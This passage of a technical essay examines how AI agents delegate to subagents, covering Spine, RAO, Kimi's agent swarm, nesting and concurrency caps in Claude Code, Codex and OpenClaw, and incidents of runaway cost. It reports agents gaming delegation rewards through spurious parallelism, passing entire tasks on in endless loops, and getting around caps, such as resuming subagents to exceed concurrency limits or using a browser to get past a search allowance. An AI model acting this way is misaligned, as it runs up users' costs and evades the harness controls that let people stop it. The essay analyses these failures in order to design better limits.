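Many tasks are less sensitive to errors. If one call in the complaints example mislabels a few messages, the total is slightly off but still useful. Parents can also catch failures by checking reports. If a parent catches half of them and retries each once, a layer's success rate rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and three layers succeed 84% of the time. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but agents that share a model also tend to share its mistakes.

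Kim and colleagues found that a single agent also loses information. Yang and colleagues point out that an early mistake can persist to the end of one long chain of reasoning, while returning from a subtask deletes its reasoning and passes on only the answer. An extra layer therefore helps if it loses less information than a longer context would.

### Subtasks without extra agents

*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) questions whether each subtask needs its own agent. Delegating a subtask gives the work to another agent and keeps the details out of the parent's context, and *Spine* separates these two effects.

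In Spine, an agent marks the start of a subtask, does the work itself, and marks the end with a short result. It can open further subtasks inside the first. Before the next model call, the harness removes the details of the finished subtask from the context and leaves only the result. The full record stays in storage. The agent can still start subagents for independent work that can run in parallel.

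For example, an agent updating a large program might open a subtask to fix one part, and within that subtask open another to run the tests. After the tests pass, a sentence such as "all parser tests pass" replaces the pages of test output in the context. In a recorded run on the shell program Nushell, closing one large subtask reduced the model's input from 65,815 tokens to 19,207.

This avoids one source of loss, because an agent that opens a subtask in Spine still has the unfinished parent task in its context, while a new subagent usually starts with only its brief. The subtask's result can still omit something the parent needs later. The context also grows with each unfinished layer, so Spine can't reach the enormous depths in the theorem, where each call starts with its own short context.

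Xiang and colleagues built Spine into Codex and tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol on seven software projects with 98 milestones. The score depends on whether new features work and whether old ones still work.

| Method | Score | Milestones completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Codex | 38.1% | 14 | $681 |
| One agent, one level of subtasks | 37.1% | 13 | $596 |
| Subagents that can start subagents | 42.4% | 17 | $1,750 |
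| Spine | 42.6% | 19 | $461 |

Recursive subagents did better than ordinary Codex, but Spine matched their score at about a quarter of the cost. The subagent version made 32,650 model requests, compared with Spine's 8,792. In one milestone, a parent agent waited for its subagents twelve times and tried to create fourteen, but the harness blocked three of those attempts because too many subagents were already running. A single agent, however, must do its subtasks one after another.

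Depth still helped when there was only one agent. When Xiang and colleagues limited Spine to one level of subtasks on three of the projects, scores fell from 36.4% to 28.6%, from 72.4% to 66.8% and from 33.7% to 27.4%, and costs rose by 16% to 24%. With only one level, details from the inner subtasks stayed in the context longer. At least in this kind of programming work, much of the benefit of recursion seems to come from clearing finished work from the context at the right moments, which doesn't require more agents.

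A single agent is also easier to stop. An agent in Spine could keep opening subtasks forever, but if it starts no subagents, every pass goes through the same loop. One counter in the harness then covers the whole run, however deep the subtasks go.

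## Training models to delegate: Recursive Agent Optimization and Kimi's agent swarm

In most of the systems described so far, developers shaped delegation through prompts. Anthropic wrote rules about effort into its prompt, and Cursor raised the fan-out by asking for 20 to 100 tasks. Two systems from 2026 instead train the model itself to delegate well: Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), a method from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, and the agent swarm of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.

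Recursive Agent Optimization and Kimi's agent swarm both use reinforcement learning. A model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a score. The training program then adjusts the model to make the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Over many tasks, the model learns to make choices that tend to lead to high scores, without needing to be shown examples of good delegation.

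### One score for many agents

This works less well when one score has to cover a whole spawn tree. Suppose three subagents research house prices in Leeds, York and Sheffield, and only the Sheffield report is wrong. If the boss agent recommends the wrong town as a result and every agent receives the final score of 0, training discourages the good work along with the bad. If the boss agent ignores the faulty report and gives the right answer, training rewards the Sheffield subagent for its mistake. Working out which agents deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the tree grows. RAO deals with it by scoring every agent separately, while Moonshot trains only the boss agent.

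### How RAO trains the whole tree

RAO's agents write Python code, as recursive language models do, and the code can call a function named launch_subagent. The function starts a new copy of the same model with its own goal and an empty context, then returns the copy's result to the parent's program. A parent can start subagents one at a time or many at once, and the subagents can start their own.

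The harness limits the depth of the tree and the number of steps each agent may take. On crafting tasks, Gandhi and colleagues allowed a depth of 6 in training and 12 in testing. The depth limit was 4 for web research and 2 for questions about long documents. Each agent could take 25 steps, or 15 on the document questions. These limits don't keep a tree small, because an agent can start any number of subagents in one step. Even if each agent started only one per step, a tree of depth 6 could have 25⁶, or about 244 million, agents in its bottom layer.

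Each agent's reward is

own success + λ × (the share of its direct subagents that succeeded).

Success is a number from 0 to 1. A program checks it on the crafting tasks, and GPT-5-mini judges the subagents' work on the other two. With λ = 0.4, if an agent and two of its three subagents succeed, the agent receives 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. Gandhi and colleagues used this bonus only on the long documents, to get delegation started. Elsewhere they set λ to 0, so delegating raised an agent's reward only if it helped the agent do its own task. The formula has no penalty for spawning.

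The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares every agent's reward with the average reward of the root agents in the other seven attempts. If four of those seven roots succeeded and λ is 0, the average is 0.57. A successful subagent's reward is then 0.43 above the average, even if its own root failed, and an unsuccessful subagent's reward is 0.57 below it. In the three-town example, training would now encourage the work on Leeds and York and discourage the work on Sheffield.

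The method also gives each layer the same total weight, so that lower layers don't dominate training merely because they contain more agents. If there are 16 agents at depth 2 for every root, the root counts 16 times as much as any one of them. On medium crafting tasks, the full method reached a success rate of 89%. Giving every agent the root's score instead of its own lowered this to 79%, removing the weights lowered it to 75%, and doing both lowered it to 61%.

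### Deeper trees on harder tasks

The crafting test, TextCraft-Synth, resembles Minecraft with invented recipes. An item may need ingredients that the agent has to craft first, and those may need others. Easy tasks have two or three layers of recipes, medium tasks four to six, and hard tasks seven to nine. The 4-billion-parameter model trained only on medium tasks. Oolong-Real contains questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive requires a chain of web searches.

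The baseline is the same model trained to work alone. The table lists the single agent's figure first and the recursive agent's second. Times and token counts cover only tasks on which both agents had some success.

| Test | Score | Seconds per task | Thousands of tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 97% / 100% | 6.6 / 8.8 | 25 / 34 |
| Crafting, medium | 87% / 98% | 38.1 / 20.9 | 775 / 181 |
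| Crafting, hard | 20% / 88% | 180.0 / 73.3 | 8,619 / 1,225 |
| Oolong-Real | 20.3% / 32.0% | 12.6 / 175.4 | 15 / 325 |
| DeepDive | 24% / 40% | 13.3 / 233.0 | 20 / 561 |

The results on the hard crafting tasks are the best evidence so far that deep recursion can work. Wang's models, which weren't trained to delegate, had gained nothing from a second level of delegation, but RAO's agents delegated up to 10 levels deep and solved 88% of the hard tasks, which were harder than any in training. They did equally well when each agent's context was only 8,000 tokens, while the single agent solved none of the hard tasks with a context of that size.

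Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent 25 attempts at each task and counted a success if any of them worked. It still solved only 48% of the hard tasks, with about twice as many steps as the recursive agent. The recursive agent also used fewer tokens, because the single agent had to reread a very long history. (Nearly all of the single agent's tokens were repeated text of the kind that providers often discount, so the difference in cost would be smaller.)

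But crafting suits recursion unusually well. Every recipe breaks down into smaller recipes, and a tool tells the agent how many layers an item has. Ordinary requests don't come with a layer count, and as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, their subtasks may be nothing like the original task. The study also doesn't include a trained agent limited to one layer of subagents, so it doesn't show how much the deeper layers add.

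The other two tests give less evidence for depth. On Oolong-Real, nearly all successful runs used a single layer, though the harness allowed two. The single agent was also at a disadvantage there, because the transcripts didn't fit in the 32,000-token context it had in training. It learned to search the text for patterns instead of reading it, which was fast but inaccurate.

On DeepDive, the recursive agent did use more layers. The test has only 50 questions, so the difference in scores is 20 correct answers against 12, and chance could explain some of it. Only 1.6% of the recursive agent's subagents ran in parallel, compared with 83.9% on the crafting tasks, because each search depended on the one before. On questions that both agents could answer, the single agent needed about 5 steps, while the recursive agent took 121 and used 28 times as many tokens. It had learned to delegate even when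 one agent was enough. The judge could fail a subagent for wasteful delegation, but the reward included no explicit penalty for steps or tokens.

When Gandhi and colleagues tried an easier task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first but ended up no better than the single agent.

### Kimi's trained boss agent

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes a simpler hierarchy, with only one layer of subagents. One boss agent creates the subagents during the run, and they work in parallel. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls this kind of system an "agent swarm". Kimi's boss agent has one tool for creating a subagent with a name and standing instructions, and another for assigning it a task. The subagents can search and browse the web.

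In Kimi's agent swarm, only the boss agent learns. The subagents run on a fixed earlier version of the model, and training treats their reports like search results, as information the boss agent has to use well. The boss agent can learn to handle wrong reports by writing clearer instructions or checking doubtful ones. The Kimi Team began with small models as subagents to save computation, then moved to larger ones.

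The training tasks include broad web searches, large batches of downloads and long documents. The prompts don't include an instruction for the boss agent to delegate, but a single agent would struggle to finish these tasks within the step limits.

### Learning to delegate too little or too much

A boss agent can easily learn not to delegate. Early in training, it writes poor instructions and combines its subagents' reports badly, so it may score higher by doing the work itself. Training then makes delegation rarer, so the agent gets less practice at it. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. RAO's agent briefly had a similar problem on Oolong-Real, when it began printing whole transcripts into its own context and ran out of room. It later returned to splitting them among subagents.

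One remedy is to reward the boss agent for starting subagents, but it can then earn the reward by starting many with nothing useful to do, which the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. Gandhi and colleagues showed this happening when they based their bonus on the number of successful subagents instead of the share. With λ = 0.4, three trivial subtasks then earn 1.2, more than an agent gets for completing its own task. The number of subagents grew out of control, and the success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps.

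Using the share limits the bonus to 0.4 regardless of the number of subagents, and training stayed stable. But one trivial subtask can earn the full 0.4, so an agent may still have a reason to start one pointless subagent, though not dozens.

Moonshot's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance

"Parallel" rewards starting subagents, "finish" rewards having them complete their subtasks, and "performance" measures the quality of the final result. The "finish" reward is meant to prevent spurious parallelism, but it can't do this alone because trivial subtasks are easy to complete. The better safeguard is shrinking λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two rewards, to zero during training. The boss agent is rewarded for delegating while it learns how, but by the end its reward depends only on the final result.

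### Counting the longest chain of work

The Kimi Team also limits runs by "critical steps" instead of total steps. Each time the boss agent acts, the harness counts the boss agent's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent it started:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (boss agent's steps + slowest subagent's steps).

Suppose the boss agent takes one step to start three subagents, which take 20, 25 and 60 steps, and one more step to write the answer. The agents take 107 steps in total, but only 62 of these are critical steps (1 + 60 + 1). If the boss agent had divided the longest job between two subagents that took 30 steps each, there would be only 32 critical steps. The measure therefore encourages the boss agent to split up the longest job.

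Counting critical steps does little to discourage waste. If the boss agent also started ten useless subagents that took 15 steps each, the total steps would rise from 107 to 257, but the critical steps would stay at 62. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes the measure as penalising false parallelism. Under the formula, though, a useless subagent adds no critical steps unless it is the slowest in its group. The Kimi Team says only that excessive splitting brings "little benefit". Its general training method includes a reward for using fewer tokens, but the team doesn't say in its technical report whether this counts the subagents' tokens.

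### What the swarm gained

The swarm did better than a single K2.5 agent on all three benchmarks in Moonshot's comparison:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp seems to come from managing context, as with recursive language models. Its 17.8-point lead was over a single agent that failed any question that overfilled its context. When the harness let the single agent discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which cut the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. Moonshot designed the tasks in its own benchmark to reward parallel work, so a large gain there is unsurprising.

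The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, the single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long as the swarm to reach the same score, and the gap was widest at the highest scores. The report doesn't give total token use, but Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* says that swarm tasks use "significantly more credits" than ordinary agent tasks. The report also doesn't test an untrained boss agent with the same tools, so we can't tell how much of the swarm's advantage comes from training.

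In one demonstration, the boss agent had to make a web page about 24 hours of video from a computer game. It started 32 subagents, one for each video file, and later nine more to extract short clips.

Moonshot AI's product announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The help page, which lists K3 as the swarm's model, still describes training only the boss agent.

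One of Moonshot's examples suggests that the number of subagents may depend on how many the system allows. The task was to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* reports that the K2.5 swarm started 100 subagents. The help page for the later version reports 300 for what appears to be the same task. Each number was the advertised maximum at the time. The numbers also fit the task, which covers 100 niches and 300 creators. Moonshot doesn't show that tripling the number of subagents improved the answer.

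### Whether a trained model needs limits

The two systems differ most in depth and in which agents they train:

| | RAO | Kimi's agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Up to 6 in training and 12 in testing | 1 |
| Agents that learn | All of them | The boss agent |
| Reward for delegating | Up to 0.4 on one test, otherwise none | Yes, but shrinks to zero |
| Limits in the harness | Depth, and steps per agent | Steps for the boss agent and for each subagent |

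A harness might not need limits if training could teach a model exactly when to delegate, and RAO provides some support for this idea. In successful crafting runs, the tree's depth roughly matched the recipe's, so the model was adjusting to the task rather than delegating as far as it could. But these figures leave out the failed runs, where runaway spawning is most likely to appear.

The depth limit did matter on DeepDive. Runs on the questions that only the recursive agent solved had an average maximum depth of 4, the deepest the harness allowed. Some might have gone deeper without the limit.

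When RAO trains a model on DeepDive, the language model that judges each run also has instructions to fail a subagent that keeps passing on nearly its whole task, even if its answer is right. This should make endless chains of delegation less likely, but the judge scores runs only during training. Once the trained model is in use, only the depth limit prevents such a chain.

Kimi's swarm had hard limits in Moonshot's tests too. On BrowseComp, the boss agent could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so no chain of work could exceed 15 × (1 + 100) = 1,515 steps. On WideSearch, every agent could take up to 100 steps. On Moonshot's own benchmark, the limits were 100 for the boss agent and 50 for each subagent. It is less clear whether the product enforces a fixed cap, because its help page mentions both "up to 4,000" steps and "over 4,000" tool calls. The figure may just describe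 how large runs get.

Training lowers the risk of runaway spawning mainly on tasks similar to those the model was trained on. If 5% of requests are unfamiliar and agents working on them start an average of 1.3 subagents each, then under the branching model about 2% of all runs never end, even if agents delegate sparingly on all other requests.

A penalty for each subagent could reduce waste. With a penalty of 0.05 per subagent, the increase in success on hard crafting tasks, from 0.20 to 0.88, would justify up to 13 subagents. On easy tasks, the increase from 0.97 to 1.00 wouldn't justify even one. But if the penalty were too high, the model could stop delegating altogether. The model also can't learn from a run that never ends, because that run never receives a score. Training therefore still depends on hard limits in the harness to cut off such runs.

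## Nesting limits in Claude Code and Codex, and the runaway runs users reported

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both limit how deeply subagents can be nested and how many can run at once, but these limits don't restrict the total number of subagents a run can start. Claude Code also capped the total for three weeks in the summer of 2026, but Anthropic removed that cap.

### What an agent does at the limit

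In Claude Code, an agent starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent. The harness carries out the call, so it can track how deep each subagent is. By default, subagents can form three layers below the main conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the harness withholds the Agent tool from subagents in the lowest permitted layer, so they must do their work themselves and return one summary. The limit therefore doesn't depend on the model following an instruction not to delegate.

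Suppose a user asks for a code review. The main agent starts a reviewer, and the reviewer starts a verifier for each problem it finds. The verifiers are in the second layer, so each can start helpers, but the helpers are in the third layer and can't start agents of their own. If the user lowers the limit to one layer, the reviewer has to check every problem itself.

One kind of subagent, a fork, keeps the Agent tool at the limit. It starts with a copy of its parent's conversation instead of an empty context, and it inherits the parent's list of tools. If it calls the Agent tool at the limit, it gets an error. The list probably stays the same because changing it would stop the computer from reusing its work on text it has already processed. But the failed call uses up a pass, and the model may try again. *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex returns an error to any subagent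 that tries to spawn at the limit.

### Two months of changes to Claude Code

Anthropic changed Claude Code's limits repeatedly between June and August 2026. Most of these dates come from Anthropic's changelog:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Subagents can start subagents, up to five layers deep |
| 17 July | A session can start at most 200 subagents |
| 19 July | New instructions tell Claude to delegate less |
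| 21 July | At most 20 subagents run at once, and nesting is off by default |
| 24 July | Nesting is on again, up to three layers |
| 7 August | The cap of 200 subagents per session is gone |

Before June, subagents in Claude Code could not start other subagents. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* noted that the official documentation still included the old rule in three places after the change. Anthropic (2026) announced in a weekly digest that the limit of five layers would prevent "runaway concurrent trees". But a depth limit does little to control how many agents are in each layer. If every agent above the bottom layer starts five subagents, a tree of that depth has 3,906 agents, including the main agent. The changelog doesn't list a cap on the number of subagents until five weeks later.

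At first, the depth limit didn't work for foreground subagents, which make their parent wait. These subagents could start unlimited chains of further subagents until Anthropic fixed the bug.

Two other changes in July may have made the caps more urgent. On 1 July, Anthropic finished making subagents run in the background by default, so the main agent could keep working and starting more subagents before any had reported back. On 7 July, it made subagents less likely to pass their entire task to another subagent. Passing on the entire task is the simplest way for a chain of delegation to go on forever, and the fix implies that agents had been doing it. Anthropic doesn't report how often it happened or how much the change helped.

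The stated purpose of the cap of 200 on 17 July was to stop "runaway delegation loops". New instructions to the model followed two days later. As Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026) summarises them, Claude should start subagents only if the user asks for them or names a type of agent. It shouldn't start several just because of a word such as "thorough", or start one only to double-check work the main agent can handle. Like the rules about effort in Anthropic's research system, these instructions are only written advice.

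Nesting was off for only three days. Anthropic gives no reason for turning it back on, but the same release introduced Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that may have been better at deciding when to delegate. The changelog lists no changes to the depth limit after the one on 24 July, and in November the documentation still gave the defaults as three layers and 20 subagents running at once.

### Twenty at a time, forever

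A depth limit meets only one of the three conditions needed to guarantee that a run ends. Claude Code's caps don't ensure that each agent starts finitely many subagents or that each agent halts. According to Anthropic's documentation, a session can start any number of subagents.

Suppose the main agent starts 20 subagents to look for bugs, waits ten minutes for their reports, then starts 20 more, and keeps repeating this. The tree never has more than one layer of subagents, and no more than 20 run at once. But the main agent starts 120 subagents an hour, or 2,880 a day, for as long as it keeps finding something to check. The old cap of 200 subagents would have stopped the spawning after 100 minutes.

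A run can also go on forever with only two agents. When a subagent finishes, the agent that started it can resume it, with its full history, and give it more to do, and could repeat this each time the subagent reports. A cap that counted only new subagents wouldn't have stopped this, because resuming a subagent doesn't start a new one. Developers can give a type of subagent a maximum number of turns, but this limits only each stretch of work, because the main agent can also resume a subagent that has reached the maximum.

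Resuming also gets around the concurrency cap. The harness checks the cap when an agent starts a subagent but not when it resumes one. If 20 subagents are running and the main agent resumes another 20 that have finished, 40 run at once. The resumed subagents count towards the total, so the main agent can't start a new one until the number running falls below 20.

The cap of 20 subagents at a time doesn't apply in ultracode, a mode that began as a keyword for starting dynamic workflows. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a script that coordinates what Anthropic describes as "dozens to hundreds of subagents". The exemption makes sense because the cap would slow these jobs down, but it also removes the cap in the sessions where a mistake could start the most agents.

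Workflows have separate limits. A developer can raise the number of agents running at once in a workflow to as many as 256. Workflows also have a size setting, but it is only advice to the model. At the medium level, the advice was originally to aim for fewer than 15 agents, and Anthropic lowered this to 10 in September.

An agent that can run commands on the user's computer may also be able to start other agents without the Agent tool, by launching a new copy of Claude Code from the command line. The concurrency cap blocks only subagents that Claude starts with the Agent tool, so the copy would presumably have its own limits.

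Anthropic seems to have met a similar problem with web searches. In October it changed the notice that Claude receives after using up its search allowance, adding an instruction not to get around the limit by using a search engine through a browser.

### Limits that a person can renew

Anthropic removed the cap of 200 because it made long sessions refuse new subagents. A cap on a whole session can't distinguish a runaway loop from a lot of ordinary work. A developer who keeps one session open and uses 30 subagents a day would reach 200 on the seventh day, though nothing has gone wrong. (The user could reset the count by clearing the conversation, but would lose the context as well.)

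On the same day, Anthropic had introduced a cap of 200 web searches per session to stop runaway search loops. In October it also changed this cap, and interactive sessions now get 100 more searches every hour, or up to 2,400 a day. The cap therefore slows a loop in these sessions but doesn't stop it.

Usage limits have changed in the same way. Subagents draw on the same allowance as the main conversation, so a runaway session on a subscription eventually uses it up. Until August, a session that reached the limit waited for the user. Now Claude Code continues by default when the allowance resets, so a loop that reaches the limit overnight can start again before anyone looks at it.

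Claude Code has another kind of limit that could work better for subagents. In the desktop app, a session can send 20 messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type something. Two sessions that only answer each other must therefore stop messaging after at most 40 messages. Similarly, an idle session with a long job running in the background can check on the job three times, and the user's next message allows three more checks.

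A cap on subagents could renew in the same way. If it allowed 200 subagents after each message from the user, the developer who uses 30 a day would never reach it, and the loop that starts 20 every ten minutes would still stop after 100 minutes. But a legitimate overnight job might need 500, so the user would have to raise the cap beforehand and have some idea of how large to make it.

Claude Code's loop command repeats a task, and in one mode Claude sets when the next round starts. If Claude finished a round without scheduling another, the harness used to schedule one anyway. Since 6 November, the loop has ended instead, unless the user restores the old behaviour. The new default is safer if nobody is watching, but it may stop some jobs before they are finished.

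In late September, Claude Code also began stopping background commands after 30 minutes by default, with a maximum of two hours. Three days later, Anthropic restricted this limit to unattended sessions. Background commands can now run indefinitely in a terminal or code editor, where someone is likely to be watching.

### Codex and OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can use through chat apps. Its defaults, given in OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, allow deeper trees than those of Claude Code or Codex:

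| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, June 2026 | OpenClaw, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of subagents | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Subagents at once | 20 per session | 6 | 5 active per agent |
| Total over a run | No limit | None listed | None listed |

Codex had the strictest defaults. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked, and those subagents couldn't start more. OpenAI warned that raising the depth limit could turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out". In OpenAI's own example, a user asks for one agent for each of six checks on a code change, such as security and bugs. With one layer, this starts six subagents. If a higher limit allowed three layers and each subagent followed the same instruction, there would be 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subagents.

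Soon afterwards, Codex gained a "proactive" mode, in which it can start subagents without a request. In the older mode, a person had to ask before any subagent could start. Without that check, the harness needs some other way to stop a run. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, recommends combining the proactive mode with a cap of six subagents at once and a token budget, though only the budget limits the whole run.

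OpenClaw's cap of five applies to each agent separately, including nested ones. It counts only active subagents, so an agent can start another as soon as one finishes. With five layers of subagents, these settings would allow 3,906 agents to be active at once, though the computer or the model provider's own limits would probably stop the tree from growing that large. In Claude Code, a single cap covers the session's ordinary subagents at every depth, which makes the number running much easier to predict.

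The systems also respond differently when too many subagents are running. In Claude Code the attempt fails, and the error tells Claude not to retry. The agent can then do the work itself or wait for a place to become free. In Codex, according to Vaughan, the request joins a queue and starts when another subagent finishes. A queue makes the run longer but doesn't make it smaller. (In Xiang and colleagues' experiments on Codex, by contrast, the harness blocked the extra subagents, so this may vary between versions.)

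A queue can stop a run from ending. Suppose a user raises Codex's depth limit to two, and six subagents fill all the places. Each then tries to start a helper and waits for its report. If a waiting subagent keeps its place, none of the helpers can start, so none of the six can finish. This deadlock uses no tokens, so a token budget wouldn't end it, but a time limit would. Claude Code avoids it because the request fails instead of waiting, and OpenClaw avoids it by giving each parent its own places. It can't happen with Codex's default limit of one layer, because only the main agent can start subagents.

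A model can also receive misleading information about its limits. A page on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, reproduces the description of the spawning tool that Codex's newer multi-agent system gives the model. According to the description, a new agent can start its own subagents. If the depth limit is one, however, the harness blocks this. The main agent might therefore give a subagent a job that is too big for one context and that the subagent can't divide among subagents of its own.

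Codex has an experimental tool that runs a batch of workers and is guaranteed to finish. It starts one worker for each row of a table, for example to review a thousand files, and each worker has a default time limit of 30 minutes. With six running at once, a thousand workers need at most 167 rounds, so the batch must end within about three and a half days, whatever the workers do. If a worker exits without reporting, its row gets an error and the other workers continue. The guarantee covers only one batch, because the main agent could start another.

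### What low caps cost

When an agent can't delegate, its context fills with work it could have handed to subagents. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example has 12 findings to check, and each check requires reading 8,000 tokens of code. Without verifiers, the reviewer ends up with 96,000 tokens of code in its context instead of 12 short reports. If it makes one pass per check, it rereads the code from earlier checks each time and processes 624,000 tokens in total, compared with 96,000 for the 12 verifiers together. It also has to do the checks one after another.

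The reviewer may also be less critical of its own findings than a separate verifier would be.

A concurrency cap can have the same effect as a nesting limit. If Claude Code's main agent starts 20 subagents at once, it reaches the cap, and any subagent that then tries to delegate gets an error, even though the depth limit allows two more layers. If the main agent starts only five, 15 more can run below them. The shape of the tree therefore depends on which agents start subagents first, and of two subagents with similar tasks, one may be able to delegate while the other can't.

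Still, a low depth limit probably does little harm on most tasks. Claude Code's default would have prevented the ten-layer trees that helped Gandhi and colleagues' model with crafting, but Yuan and colleagues found that extra layers mostly lowered scores on more ordinary tasks.

A low cap on the total number of subagents would hurt broad tasks more. Kimi's agent swarm can use up to 300 subagents, all in one layer, and Claude Code's old cap would not have allowed that many. Looking up facts about 300 companies may need them all, but the total would be the same if a runaway agent looked up one company 300 times.

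### A run of 826 tasks

In July 2026, a Codex run reportedly started 826 child tasks at an estimated cost of $78,000, or about $94 per task. The user may have paid much less, for instance under a subscription.

It is unclear whether any cap was active during the run. A cap of six at a time, the default in OpenAI's June documentation, would not have prevented it, because the tasks could have run in 138 batches. At ten minutes per batch, that would take 23 hours. Claude Code's cap of 20 would allow the same number of tasks in 42 batches.

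Lowering the concurrency cap helps by giving the user more time to notice a runaway run. If each task takes ten minutes and six run at once, a user who checks after an hour finds 36 finished or nearly finished tasks, at a cost of about $3,400. With 20 running at once, the user finds 120 tasks, at a cost of about $11,300. If nobody checks, both runs eventually cost the same.

If the main agent started all 826 tasks itself, a depth limit would have made no difference. A cap of 200 tasks in total would have stopped the run at about $19,000, assuming the tasks cost roughly the same. That is still a large bill, so a spending limit would protect the user more directly, provided it covers every subagent. The July release that introduced Claude Code's concurrency cap also fixed a bug in which its spending limit failed to stop some background work, according to the release notes on *github anthropics/claude-code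 v2.1.217*.

A user who notices a runaway run also needs a way to stop every agent in it. In OpenClaw, cancelling an agent cancels every agent below it. If the user resets the conversation and some subagents can't be cancelled, OpenClaw reports the failure before clearing anything. Since 30 September, the Stop button in Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor has ended only the main agent's current turn. Background subagents keep running, but the user can stop them one by one.

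## Sixty-three budget overruns, and a shared budget as a way to stop a run

The Codex run of 826 tasks is one of many cases in which agents spent far more than their users expected. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from 21 open-source projects, from 2023 to April 2026. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. In another, a Claude Code user lost $235 in four days because the program kept summarising its own context.

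*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a much larger loss. Two of the four agents in a research system got stuck asking for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. The bill came to $47,000. A nesting limit wouldn't have stopped a loop between two agents, but a $500 budget for the whole system would have ended it in under three hours at the average rate of spending.

### How Khan found and sorted the cases

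Khan started with popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Each project had either a budget setting or a bug report with overspending in its title. Khan searched the projects' bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates and kept 110. In 63 of these, users reported actual overspending. In another 28, the project's maintainers acknowledged that its budget feature was missing or broken. The rest were 14 requests for such a feature and 5 borderline cases.

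Khan searched for overspending, so the catalogue can show that the problem recurs across many projects, but not how common it is. Khan also checked 20 popular projects chosen without budget-related search terms and found similar problems in 12, though only one person judged those reports. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but people rarely file bug reports about overruns that were prevented.

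A second person, who hadn't seen Khan's labels, also sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, feature requests and comments by maintainers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The count of 63 is less certain than this agreement suggests, because it comes from a different division of the reports and nobody can recompute it from the published labels alone.

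Khan also grouped the 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that are hard to see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing contexts | 13 | 7 |
| Storage that multiplies costs | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings that the software silently ignores | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

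The two people agreed only moderately here (kappa of 0.44), so the counts are rough. Many incidents have more than one cause. For example, an agent might retry too often because the software ignores the setting that limits retries.

The 11 delegation cases come from all 110 reports, so some may not be confirmed overruns. More than twice as many reports involve retries, so the counts don't support Khan's claim that the catalogue "most often records" a budget check that fails when several subagents run at once. A budget therefore has to cover every model call, including retries, not just the spawning of new agents.

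### Why a shared budget ends a run

Suppose every model call costs at least c, and the harness pays for all of them from one budget, B. The run can then make at most B/c calls. Every agent makes at least one call, so at most B/c agents can run. With a budget of $10 and a minimum cost of one cent per call, that is 1,000 agents, whatever the depth or fan-out of the tree. (The harness still needs a time limit for commands that hang.)

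The argument fails if each agent gets its own copy of the budget. Suppose the harness gives every agent $10. A tree with a fan-out of five and a depth of three has 156 agents, which can spend $1,560 in total. Without a limit on depth, there is no limit on total spending.

A shared budget also fails if something keeps resetting it. Docker, a company that makes software for packaging and running programs, offers a budget that covers all the subagents in a session. Starting a new session resets the budget, but sending another message doesn't. This is reasonable if a person starts each session, but an agent that could start new sessions itself would have no overall limit.

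Finally, the harness can check the budget too late. It learns the exact cost of a call only when the call ends. If it waits until then to check the balance, every call in progress can overspend. Twenty agents making calls of up to $0.50 each at once could exceed the budget by almost $10.

Khan tested five common tools with a budget of two cents on a task in which an agent kept retrying. All five overspent in all 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and the other two tracked the cost but checked it only after each call. In a related test with a budget of about half a cent, an agent under one of the step limits spent 14 times the budget.

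A safer method is to reserve money before each call. The harness sets aside the most the call could cost, or blocks the call if the balance is too low, and returns any unspent money afterwards. Khan's own system works this way and never overspent in these tests.

### Three subagents and one balance

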